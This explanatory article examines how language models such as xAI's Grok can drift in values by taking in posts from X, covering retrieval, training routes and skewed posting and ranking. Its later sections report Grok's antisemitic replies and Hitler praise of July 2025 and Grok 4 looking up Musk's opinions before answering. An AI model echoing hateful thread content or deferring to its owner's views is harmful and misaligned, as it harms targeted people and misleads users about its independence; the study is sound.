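# Value drift in language models that continually ingest social media

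## How a language model can take in live social media

Value drift in a language model is a lasting change between versions, which the developer did not intend, in the positions, norms and priorities that the model's answers favour. Social media is a plausible cause, because some models search posts while they answer, and some developers train their models further on posts or on users' reactions. A minority of accounts writes most of the posts on a platform or draws most of the engagement, so a model that keeps taking in posts from the platform might move toward the views those accounts express.

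The main example is Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X (formerly Twitter). Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock market listing, Grok can access about 350 million posts a day in real time.

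### Weights and context

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training sets the function's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Most of that happens in pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, more than 10 trillion tokens in Grok's case, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss

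L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Nothing in the formula separates a true sentence from a false one, or a widely held view from one that a few people repeat very often. Post-training follows. Here the developer uses example answers, comparisons between answers, or numerical rewards to shape how the model responds to people.

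A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but its context, the text it processes as it answers, changes. The context includes the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any pages or posts retrieved by a search. S&P Global (2026) points out that "learning" in a deployed model is usually just conditioning on this context, without any change to its weights.

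### Three routes for a post

Retrieval is the fastest route, taking only seconds. When a user asks about a news event, the model generates a search query, X's search system returns posts, and the model writes its answer with those posts in its context. xAI's *X Search*, the documentation for programmers who build on Grok, lists four kinds of call: a keyword search with results in "Top" or "Latest" order, a search by meaning, a search for users, and a call that fetches one post with its parent posts and replies. The model's output, rather than the programmer, determines which calls run and what search terms they use. A sample record in the documentation shows 44 posts from two searches.

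A retrieved post affects one answer and whatever follows in the same conversation, though people who ask about the same event on the same afternoon may well get answers based on much the same posts. The effect is easy to undo, because new conversations are free of the post once it is gone from X or from the search results. Programmers can also exclude up to 20 accounts or restrict the dates. The filter covers searches by keyword or meaning but not fetched threads, so an excluded account's reply can presumably still arrive inside a thread. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which xAI blamed on instructions that left the bot prone to echo users' posts, stemmed from the model's context.

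In continual pretraining, a developer resumes next-token training of an existing model on newer text, in this case social media posts, which changes the model's weights. This can help the model keep up with changes in language. Chen, Zhang and Bendersky (2021), in *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, studied Twitter data from 2013 to 2019 and found that BERT, an earlier language model, performed much worse when trained on old tweets and applied to tweets from later years. Some words had changed meaning, and the model handled new words badly. Incremental training on newer tweets cost less than building a new model and gave better results on evolving content.

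The experiments tested hashtag prediction and offensive language detection, neither of which measures much about values. But next-token training cannot teach a model only new vocabulary. The adjustment that makes a new name more probable also makes the sentences around it more probable, including any opinions they express.

Continual pretraining starts to affect users when the developer releases the new weights, which may be days or months after the posts appeared. It then affects every user, including people who never ask about anything on X. Deleting the posts at that stage doesn't undo the effect, so the developer has to return to a saved copy of the earlier weights, retrain without the posts, or train further and hope to cancel the effect.

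Users' replies and ratings enter the weights through post-training. The developer treats a thumbs-up or a typed correction as evidence of which answers are better, and adjusts the weights so that the model produces more answers of that kind. Often the developer first trains a separate model to predict ratings, then uses its predictions as the reward. If the users who give feedback lean one way politically, the reward will too, even if none of them posts a political opinion. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from 2022, gathered feedback from the public in order to improve. Post-training runs can be much shorter than pretraining, so ratings could affect the model sooner than posts in a training corpus. The changes still reach all users at once, and undoing them requires restoring older weights or training again.

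These routes can feed one another. X states on its help page for Grok that users' interactions with Grok, and the results they get, may be used for training. Those results can include answers based on retrieved posts. Deleting the posts removes them from later searches, but a training set that already contains such an answer still holds information drawn from them.

### What counts as value drift

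Nobody can reliably read a model's values from its weights, so the workable definition is based on its behaviour. A tester chooses a fixed set of questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a city should cap rents. The tester asks the model each question many times, in varied wordings, and records what share of the answers takes each position. The model's values are the stable part of that pattern.

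Write p₁(a | q) for the share of answers to question q that take position a in the older version, and p₂(a | q) for the same share in the newer one. With n questions, a simple measure of change is

D = (1/n) Σ_q ½ Σ_a |p₂(a | q) − p₁(a | q)|,

which is 0 if no share has moved and 1 if the two versions never take the same position on anything. Sampling noise alone pushes D above 0, so testers need a baseline, which they can get by running the same version twice. Suppose, to invent an example, that 60% of 200 answers favoured rent caps in spring and 75% of 200 did so in autumn. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4.6 percentage points, and a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

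If live search was on or the developer had rewritten the system prompt, a change in a model's answers may come entirely from the context rather than from drift. A new system prompt can alter every user's answers overnight without changing the weights, and the developer can reverse it just as quickly. Testers therefore have to switch search off and keep the instructions constant, which is not always possible from outside the company.

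Some lasting changes in a model's weights are not value drift. Learning the new finance minister's name is a knowledge update, and becoming more sarcastic is a change in style if the model's positions stay the same. Knowledge updates are harder to distinguish from drift than style changes are, since news that a rent cap failed somewhere might justify a different answer about rent caps. Checking whether answers to unrelated questions also changed can help.

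Drift also has to be distinguished from changes the developer wanted, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains an example of each. In an automated audit of Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, the rate at which the model validated a user's delusions rose from 0.04 to 0.08 and then fell to 0.02. The later drop was deliberate, as xAI links it to its training against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rate of cooperation with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it rose from 0.16 to 0.20 to 0.32, which xAI calls a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. This increase fits the definition of drift reasonably well, though nothing connects it with social media. None of the card's tests measures Grok's positions on contested political questions, where a pull toward X's loudest users would be most likely to appear.

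The last distinction is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a developer intended. But X says that one purpose of training on user data is to ensure that Grok "remains politically unbiased and provides balanced answers". By that standard, a shift toward any faction on X would count as drift.

### Posts from X in Grok's training

Grok first took in X posts through retrieval. Social Media Today quoted the company's statement that Grok-1, its 2023 model, "has not been pre-trained on X data". Musk was advertising Grok's real-time access to X at the time. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that by mid-2024 X had turned on, by default, a setting that let Grok train on users' posts. The Swiss data protection regulator, the FDPIC, dates the opt-out to 16 July 2024.

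X's current terms allow it to share public posts, public profiles and public audio conversations with xAI for training, along with metadata such as engagement and reposts. A developer could use this metadata to give popular posts more or less weight, but X does not state whether xAI does either. If a user opts out but then presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a conversation, that conversation can still be used for training.

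The most specific disclosures date from summer 2026 and use a standard form for models on the EU market. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, listed "social media posts" among the sources of the model's pretraining text without naming a platform. The 12 August revision, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), lists "X social media posts" instead and gives X as an example of the sites that may account for the largest share of crawled content. In both versions, the company confirms that it trains on users' interactions with Grok and excludes X users who have opted out. xAI used to disclose less, naming crawling, licensing and synthetic data as its sources in the answers recorded in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. The 2026 summaries still do not give X's share of the training text, and they describe the filtering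 of posts only as being for "quality and safety".

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026, while the summaries give June as the end of data collection. Data from the months in between presumably entered at a later stage of training. SpaceXAI has not disclosed whether that data included X posts.

New Grok weights have been arriving about once a month. Grok 4.5 reached the EU market on 14 July, and Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August. Musk then announced Grok 4.7 for about 12 September, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Grok 4.6 is a further-trained Grok 4.5, so it started from whatever the older weights had absorbed. In June, however, Musk had promised monthly models "completely trained from scratch", as Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported. Training from scratch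 discards the old weights but not the old data, so a drift caused by posts could well come back if those posts stayed in the corpus.

It is also unclear how much of what the documents describe applies to the Grok on X. Prokerala reported that in late June a model with a third as many weights as Grok 4.5 was handling Grok's work on the platform, and SpaceXAI wrote in its card that Grok 4.5 would arrive there at "a later date".

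### Other companies' access to posts

X supplies posts to Grok, and in October 2024 it told users that outside "collaborators" could also train on their data from 15 November. Morris (2024) likened this arrangement to Reddit's licensing of its content. Reddit had signed agreements with Google and OpenAI earlier that year. A licence alone does not show whether a company uses the feed for retrieval, training or both.

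Meta acknowledged in September 2024 that it had used public Facebook posts to train AI (Fortune, 2024). According to AARP, Meta does not train on private messages between friends and family, and users can object to the use of their posts, though Meta may reject the objection. Neither report gives the delay between a post's publication and its use in training, so they do not show that Meta's models train on a live feed.

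### Updates between releases

A monthly release at least gives testers a fixed model to examine. In February 2026 xAI appeared to promise faster updates. On 17 February Musk announced the public beta of Grok 4.2, which xAI's later model card calls Grok 4.20. King of Computer Media's *Musk officially announced that the public beta version of Grok 4.2* (2026) described it as having "rapid learning capabilities and weekly updates".

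This could mean several different things. xAI might have trained the weights each week on new posts from X. It might have run short rounds of post-training on testers' ratings and complaints. Or it might have left the weights alone and revised the system prompt, search tools and surrounding software, which users would also experience as a model that improves every week. Only the first of these would train the weights directly on the live feed.

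xAI's system card of 7 April does not settle the matter. It describes pretraining on public, third-party and internal data, then a targeted middle stage, then post-training on "human and synthetic reward signals". It contains no mention of weekly updates, and none of X posts as training data. Whether live posts entered any weekly weight update is therefore undisclosed. The card's results come, unless it notes otherwise, from "the final deployed checkpoint", a single saved set of weights. If the weights did change every week, those figures describe one week's model.

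The summer's training summaries leave the same question open. Both versions say that after June 2026 the model is "continuously refined on new data", but they don't name the data or the frequency, or confirm that the refined weights go to users before the next numbered release. X's help page similarly says that even after a user opts out of training, a model already in service can go on "learning as a result of its normal use". In context that sentence concerns features such as X's recommendations, so "learning" may mean only personalisation, but it may also mean training.

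It is technically possible for a language model's weights to change during use. Nvidia has published research on one such method, End-to-End Test-Time Training, which S&P Global describes as training the model to predict the next token in its context while it reads that context. A post in the context would therefore change the weights immediately. The change would outlast the conversation only if the operator kept the new weights instead of restoring the old ones. SpaceXAI's training summaries describe no such method for Grok.

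## Why a feed does not represent its users

A model that takes in posts from X receives a sample of opinion shaped by several factors, each of which can change the mix of views. Most people never join the platform, and many who do rarely post. Other users' reactions and X's ranking algorithm then affect which posts people see, and automated accounts add text that no individual user wrote.

One formula covers most of this. Let nᵢ be the number of posts that account i writes in some period, and let wᵢ be their visibility weight, meaning how likely each post is to reach the model compared with an ordinary post. If every post expresses its author's view, the share of the stream that expresses view v is

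S(v) = Σ_{i holds v} nᵢwᵢ / Σ_{all i} nᵢwᵢ.

Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 users hold view A and post 20 times each, while the other 900 disagree and post once each. If all posts are weighted equally, the 10% of users who hold view A produce 2,000 of the 2,900 posts, or 69% of the stream. If their posts also get double weight, their share rises to 4,000 of 4,900, or 82%.

An equivalent form of the formula is S(v) = p(v) × m(v)/m. Here p(v) is the fraction of users who hold the view, m(v) is the average of nᵢwᵢ among those users, and m is the average among all users. In the equal-weight example, m(A) is 20 and m is 2.9, so A's share of the stream is 6.9 times its share of the users.

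A feed distorts the mix of its users' views only if holding a view is correlated with being heard. If a tenth of the users wrote nearly everything but held the same mix of views as everyone else, m(v)/m would be close to 1 for every view, so concentrated posting alone would cause little distortion. *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks* gives a similar condition for human readers. A behaviour can look several times more common than it is if the people who engage in it have more followers, especially followers who follow few other accounts.

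Users who never post have n = 0 and drop out of both sums. No choice of weights can bring their views back.

### Who joins and who posts

Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) linked a survey of 2,791 American adults to their Twitter accounts. The users' median age was 40, compared with 47 for the public, and 60% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 52% of all adults. They were also more likely to say that immigrants strengthen the country (66% compared with 57%). These gaps are moderate, and on some other questions the users barely differed from the public.

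On Twitter in 2019, the most active 10% of American adult users wrote 80% of the tweets from that population. The median user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month in the other 90%. Yet 61% of the prolific group were Democrats or leaned Democratic, against 60% of the rest, and the two groups also had similar views on race and immigration. Posting was therefore extremely concentrated, but there was almost no partisan skew between heavy and light users, which is the case where m(v)/m stays near 1.

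Political tweets show a different pattern from tweets overall. Pew later analysed tweets from May 2020 to May 2021 and found that people aged 50 and over were 24% of American adult users but wrote 78% of the political tweets, according to The Media Leader's *Pew: one-third of tweets from US adults are political*. An older user therefore wrote on average about 11 times as many political tweets as a younger one. A model's answers on political questions presumably depend more on the political posts in its data than on posts about football, so totals for all tweets can be falsely reassuring.

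Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* examined 917 public accounts between 12 June and 12 September 2021. The top 25% of users by volume produced 97% of all tweets, and the median user in the other 75% posted nothing in a typical month. Only 14% of the top group's posts were original tweets, while 49% were retweets and 33% were replies. A training set that keeps every retweet therefore contains extra copies of posts by the people heavy users retweet, unless the developer removes duplicates.

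Both of Pew's counts cover only adults in the United States, and the 2019 study also removed institutional accounts. The stream that reaches a model includes foreign users and institutional accounts unless someone filters them out.

More recent data still show a large gap between reading and posting. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted after Twitter became X, 74% of users saw at least some political content there, but only 14% said they posted at least some. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a preprint by Oswald and colleagues on the same pattern. The pattern also appears in research on false news.

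On X, the partisan lean of the active minority reversed within four years. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared the partisan balance of users, visits and posts using the American National Election Studies, which are large surveys of US citizens. To estimate posts, Törnberg converted each respondent's stated frequency of political posting into a number, from 20 for "multiple times per day" to 0 for "never". This amounts to computing the formula with equal visibility weights.

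In 2020, Democratic voters led Republican voters by roughly 45 percentage points in posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points, although the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats had kept visiting but posted much less. A model trained on a random sample of Americans' political posts from each year would have received opposite partisan majorities, even though the user base leaned Democratic both times. The estimate is rough because it relies on self-reports and counts how posters voted rather than what they wrote, but these problems are probably too small to account for a 50-point swing.

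Törnberg also found that users posted more when there was a larger gap between their feelings toward their own party and toward the other one. The least hostile users posted the least in both years.

### What gets attention

Attention is more reliably unequal than posting. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino et al., 2026) measured how unevenly posts, likes and comments were spread across users in five-day windows on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated alternative network. Posting sometimes looked fairly even within a window, but the engagement users received was nearly always heavy-tailed, with a few accounts drawing very large amounts. The degree of inequality on each platform stayed mostly stable over time, but the accounts at the top may have changed, so there could still have been large changes in which opinions benefited.

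The share of content that comes from the most active users varies between communities and over time. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that commenting on Reddit was more concentrated among a few users in larger communities. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the top 10% of authors wrote 58% of the notes on X's Community Notes, where users write corrections to other people's posts. It also found that authorship became more even from late 2023.

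Platforms then rank posts partly by the engagement they expect. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged each tweet without knowing which feed it came from.

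The tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Anger was higher by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, so engagement is a poor guide even to what users themselves want. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Ranking by stated preference would therefore reduce the excess hostility but might well underrepresent opposing views.

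The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a longer test. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

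The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. In the formula, this means a conservative post carried about 14% more weight than a liberal one, much less than the doubling in the worked example. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds.

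The type of account mattered more than the party. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Relative to a news outlet's post, an activist's post therefore gained about three times as much weight. (The chronological feed contains only accounts that the participant already follows, so these ratios don't describe X's entire output.)

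Ranking also changes users' views and whom they follow. Participants who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative (0.12 standard deviations) in their views on policy and current events, and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was later 9 percentage points higher than for participants who had never switched. Participants who turned the algorithm off showed no comparable move back. Sorting posts by time after years of ranking therefore does not recover the feed that would have existed without ranking.

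How much of this reaches a language model depends on how the model gets its posts. The experiments measured what people see on their home feeds, whereas Grok finds posts by searching, where "Top" order presumably favours posts with more engagement and "Latest" order presumably favours people who post most often. A training set that included every public post would initially give each one equal weight, and ranking would affect it only indirectly, by influencing what users write and whom they follow. If the developer also used X's engagement data to select posts, biased opinion might not be the only problem. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* that a tweet's popularity predicted the harm from training on it better than its length did.

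### Automated accounts

An automated account, or bot, can post far more often than a person, so its post count n can be very large. Suppose two bots join the platform of 1,000 users, and each posts 500 times in favour of view C, which none of the users holds. With equal weights, C makes up 1,000 of 3,900 posts, or 26% of the stream. The formula still works, but p(C) among the human users is zero.

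Real accounts can be far more active than that. In the Reddit study, some individual accounts posted on the order of 10 million comments a month, or about four every second. Organised influence operations run some such accounts, but many have mundane purposes.

Activity is also uneven among automated accounts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examined 23 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network where all the accounts belong to AI agents. The top 1% of its 47,379 agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. An earlier analysis by Li traced 32% of the comments to four accounts. Moltbook is unusual and its figures can't be applied to X, but they suggest that activity would still be concentrated without human users.

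Accounts also can't be divided cleanly into bots and people. In Pew's 2019 survey, 25% of the most prolific tweeters said they had used automated methods that let others post on their behalf, compared with 15% of other users. A filter that deleted every account with automated posts would delete some real people's opinions, and it would affect the most prolific users most. A cap on posts per account avoids having to decide who is human, though a bot's owner can get around it by opening more accounts.

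### Who counts as loudest

A platform's "loudest" users can mean those who post most, those who get the most engagement, or those with the most extreme views, and these can be different people. In Pew's 2021 count, the most active quarter of Twitter users wrote nearly all the tweets, yet the typical member of that group received a total of 37 likes and one retweet a month. About half the posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded came from entertainment accounts, which people would seldom consider politically extreme.

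Törnberg's surveys show a link between extremity and posting. The link between extremity and engagement is less well supported. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence against a simple link between extremity and engagement. They ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, using a language model to flag political posts that showed several signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, even though participants were chosen because their feeds contained some politics.

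Moving such posts down the feed warmed participants' feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and adding more such posts cooled them by about 2.5. But the flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts in general got more than non-political ones, so a ranking system might promote hostility simply by promoting politics. That can't fully explain what Milli and colleagues saw, because the ranking they audited also increased anger among political tweets. The two studies took place about 17 months apart and used different measures, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

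Social media readers often mistake a small, vocal group for the majority. *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content* surveyed 1,090 Americans and found that they thought 43% of Reddit's users had posted severely toxic comments, when small and very active groups write most of them. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) compare social media to a distorting mirror that makes norms look more extreme than they are offline. Their argument concerns human psychology, and a language model may not make the same error, but it does receive the same unrepresentative sample, usually alongside much other text.

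The direction of the skew also varies between platforms and countries. Törnberg estimates that in 2024 Reddit's and TikTok's American users still leaned clearly Democratic, while posting on X had moved to the Republican side. During Japan's 2026 general election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast which party various fictional voters should support (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*). One version could search only the web, and the other could also search X. Access to X moved the recommendations slightly to the left. The radical-left party Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 percentage points. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that Japanese candidates across the political spectrum use X, so a search there returns a wider range of politics than an American observer might expect.

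## Reading posts while answering

A model that searches X never receives the platform's whole stream of opinion. It gets perhaps a few dozen posts that match a query, and it processes them with fixed weights. For a question q and standing instructions s, the probability that its answer takes position a is

p(a | q, s) = Σ_R P(R | q, s) × p(a | q, s, R),

where R is any set of posts and web pages that the search might return. P(R | q, s) is the probability of getting that set, and p(a | q, s, R) is the probability of position a with that set in the context.

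People on X can change P(R | q, s) by posting more, reacting to posts or falling silent, but they can't change p(a | q, s, R), which the model's weights determine. The developer can change both factors overnight by rewriting s. Much of the argument over Grok's politics is about which factor changed.

### From the query to the answer

The model starts by writing a query, and its wording limits which views the search can return. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, recorded the queries of five models before the US midterm elections. Each day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Anthropic's Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched for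 positions, while Grok searched for candidates, issues and voting procedures.

The search system then ranks the matching posts. The formula for a feed still applies, but only to posts that match, so a prolific account gains most on the subjects it posts about. A candidate with 50 posts about housing has 50 chances to appear in a search on housing, while a rival with none can't appear. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current AI tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Velez also thinks the tools are becoming more accurate, but an answer can describe one candidate accurately and still leave out a less vocal rival.

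Instructions can exclude some search results. In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). An xAI engineer blamed a colleague, and the company removed the instruction.

Markers in the context separate the remaining posts from the instructions and the user's question, but the model learns to respond to these parts differently only through training. When it answers, the model can use a post as evidence, follow it as an instruction or match its tone.

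When a model treats posts as evidence, it may repeat their claims as fact. X had a tab of news summaries that Grok generated from popular posts. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the summaries captured public sentiment well but included false stories, such as one that Narendra Modi had been ejected from India's government. Another was that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalised houses with bricks, apparently because Grok mistook jokes about his "bricks", a basketball term for badly missed shots, for evidence of vandalism.

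A post works as an instruction when the model does what its text asks. On X, requests are hard to separate from other posts because users ask Grok questions by tagging it in a thread that also contains other people's remarks. The model can also pick up a thread's tone, even if no post makes a false claim or a request. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and a plausible next post in a thread full of insults is another insult. Post-training normally works against this tendency, but in July 2025 Grok's instructions reinforced it.

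### The Grok incident of July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's public system prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. It told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. According to Fortune (2025), xAI had already told Grok in an update two months earlier not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

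On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks in its public replies. One series followed posts by a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which called children killed in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok's replies linked Jewish surnames with "extreme leftist activism", according to Czopek. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider reported that it gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. xAI shut the bot off after 5 pm Central time that day, according to News From The States.

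The Grok team published an apology and an explanation late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model. The update unexpectedly restored instructions that xAI had retired. It was live for 16 hours, which fits the time of the shutdown. xAI said the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

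xAI ran experiments on the instructions and identified three passages as responsible:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating information already in the post.

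xAI said that these lines made Grok set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and that they made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech, instead of answering responsibly or refusing. X already had extremist posts, but the new lines changed how strongly the posts in a thread affected the reply.

xAI was emphatic that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, later told lawmakers the same, according to Jewish Insider.

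The timing supports this account. The lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims had been in the public prompt for about 31 hours before the upstream update, and the posts Czopek lists from the episode are all from 8 July. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) also found the "politically incorrect" line in the system prompt of Grok 4, a new model, three days after the shutdown. If the line alone could produce praise for Hitler, Grok 4 should have produced it too. But Grok 4 may have responded to the line differently from the older model.

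There are also reasons to doubt xAI's explanation, which changed over four days. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that a post from the bot's account on 8 July mentioned being able to "update the model". On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His version is compatible with the final one, since an instruction to match the thread would make a bot more compliant. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which tone-matching can't easily explain. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the older model's prompt, apparently in response to the incident, so it presumably didn't think the line was harmless.

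The two changes may well have worked together. The 6 July lines told Grok to distrust opinions from the media but did not warn it about posts, and the retired instructions then made it imitate posts. xAI's fix is consistent with this explanation. The revised prompt told Grok to assume bias in viewpoints from "media and X users", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

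Rewriting the system prompt changed Grok's political answers. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, it declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

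xAI's claim about the underlying model is therefore plausible in a narrow sense. Nothing suggests that the weights changed on the night of 7 July, and the company removed the behaviour by removing instructions. But the weights determine how a model responds when its instructions encourage it to offend people, and the experts Czopek interviewed thought that Grok's training probably contributed. One way to test this would be to give another company's model the same instructions and threads. The experiments xAI described were on the wording of the instructions.

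### Searches for Musk's own posts

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It got back 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer on the same conflict were about Musk, according to The Verge's *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*.

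A search restricted to one account gives every other account a visibility weight of zero, which is the most extreme way for one user to dominate an answer. Musk's posts dominated because the model restricted its own search to his account, not because of how often he posts or how X ranks the results.

Grok 4's system prompt did not mention Musk's views, and it called for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model's output came from its having learned that xAI built Grok and that Musk owns xAI. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok" (SFist, 2025). On 15 July, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The habit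 of searching for Musk's views therefore probably came from the model's weights, and the opinion it gave came from the search results.

Grok's one-word answer could change from one attempt to the next, so it is weak evidence about the model's values. Another user who asked the same question got "Palestine", after Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison with arguments for both sides. According to The Decoder, Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

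xAI dealt with the problem by adding a line to the prompt. It required responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such a line can suppress a habit without removing it from the weights, and xAI said it intended to correct the model as well.

### Adding X to a web search

Incidents like these attract attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how much posts usually matter. The Japanese election study by Miyazaki and Hall is a better guide. It compared Grok with and without X search. Each version answered about 1,100 prompts a day for the seven days up to the vote on 8 February 2026. In 24 of the 25 conditions, the prompt gave a fictional voter's position on one of 12 issues.

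Access to X lowered the share of recommendations for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party by 1.4 percentage points and for the Communist Party by 1.0. Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 points, followed by Team Mirai at 0.7, the Social Democrats at 0.6 and Centrist Reform at 0.5. The small Conservative Party gained 0.4. Recommendations shifted toward smaller parties as much as toward the left. The effect was small even though Grok cited X more than any other site, for about a sixth of some 38,000 links.

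The design may hide a larger effect, however. Stating a position on an issue could change the probability of a recommendation by 50 to 98 points, which left little room for posts to affect it. When the voter stated no position, Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats in 49.8% of answers without X search and 40.7% with it. This 9-point gap is based on 216 to 306 answers per model, so its standard error is between 4 and 5 points, and Miyazaki and Hall advise treating these rates as indicative. If the gap is real, posts affect recommendations most when users give the model little other information.

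The web without X was not a neutral baseline either. All five models in the study tended to send left-leaning voters to the Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's website and newspaper, which are open to AI systems while major Japanese news outlets block them. The models often classified the party newspaper as independent journalism. (Propaganda sites can benefit from the same opening.)

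### Forced choices in the US midterms

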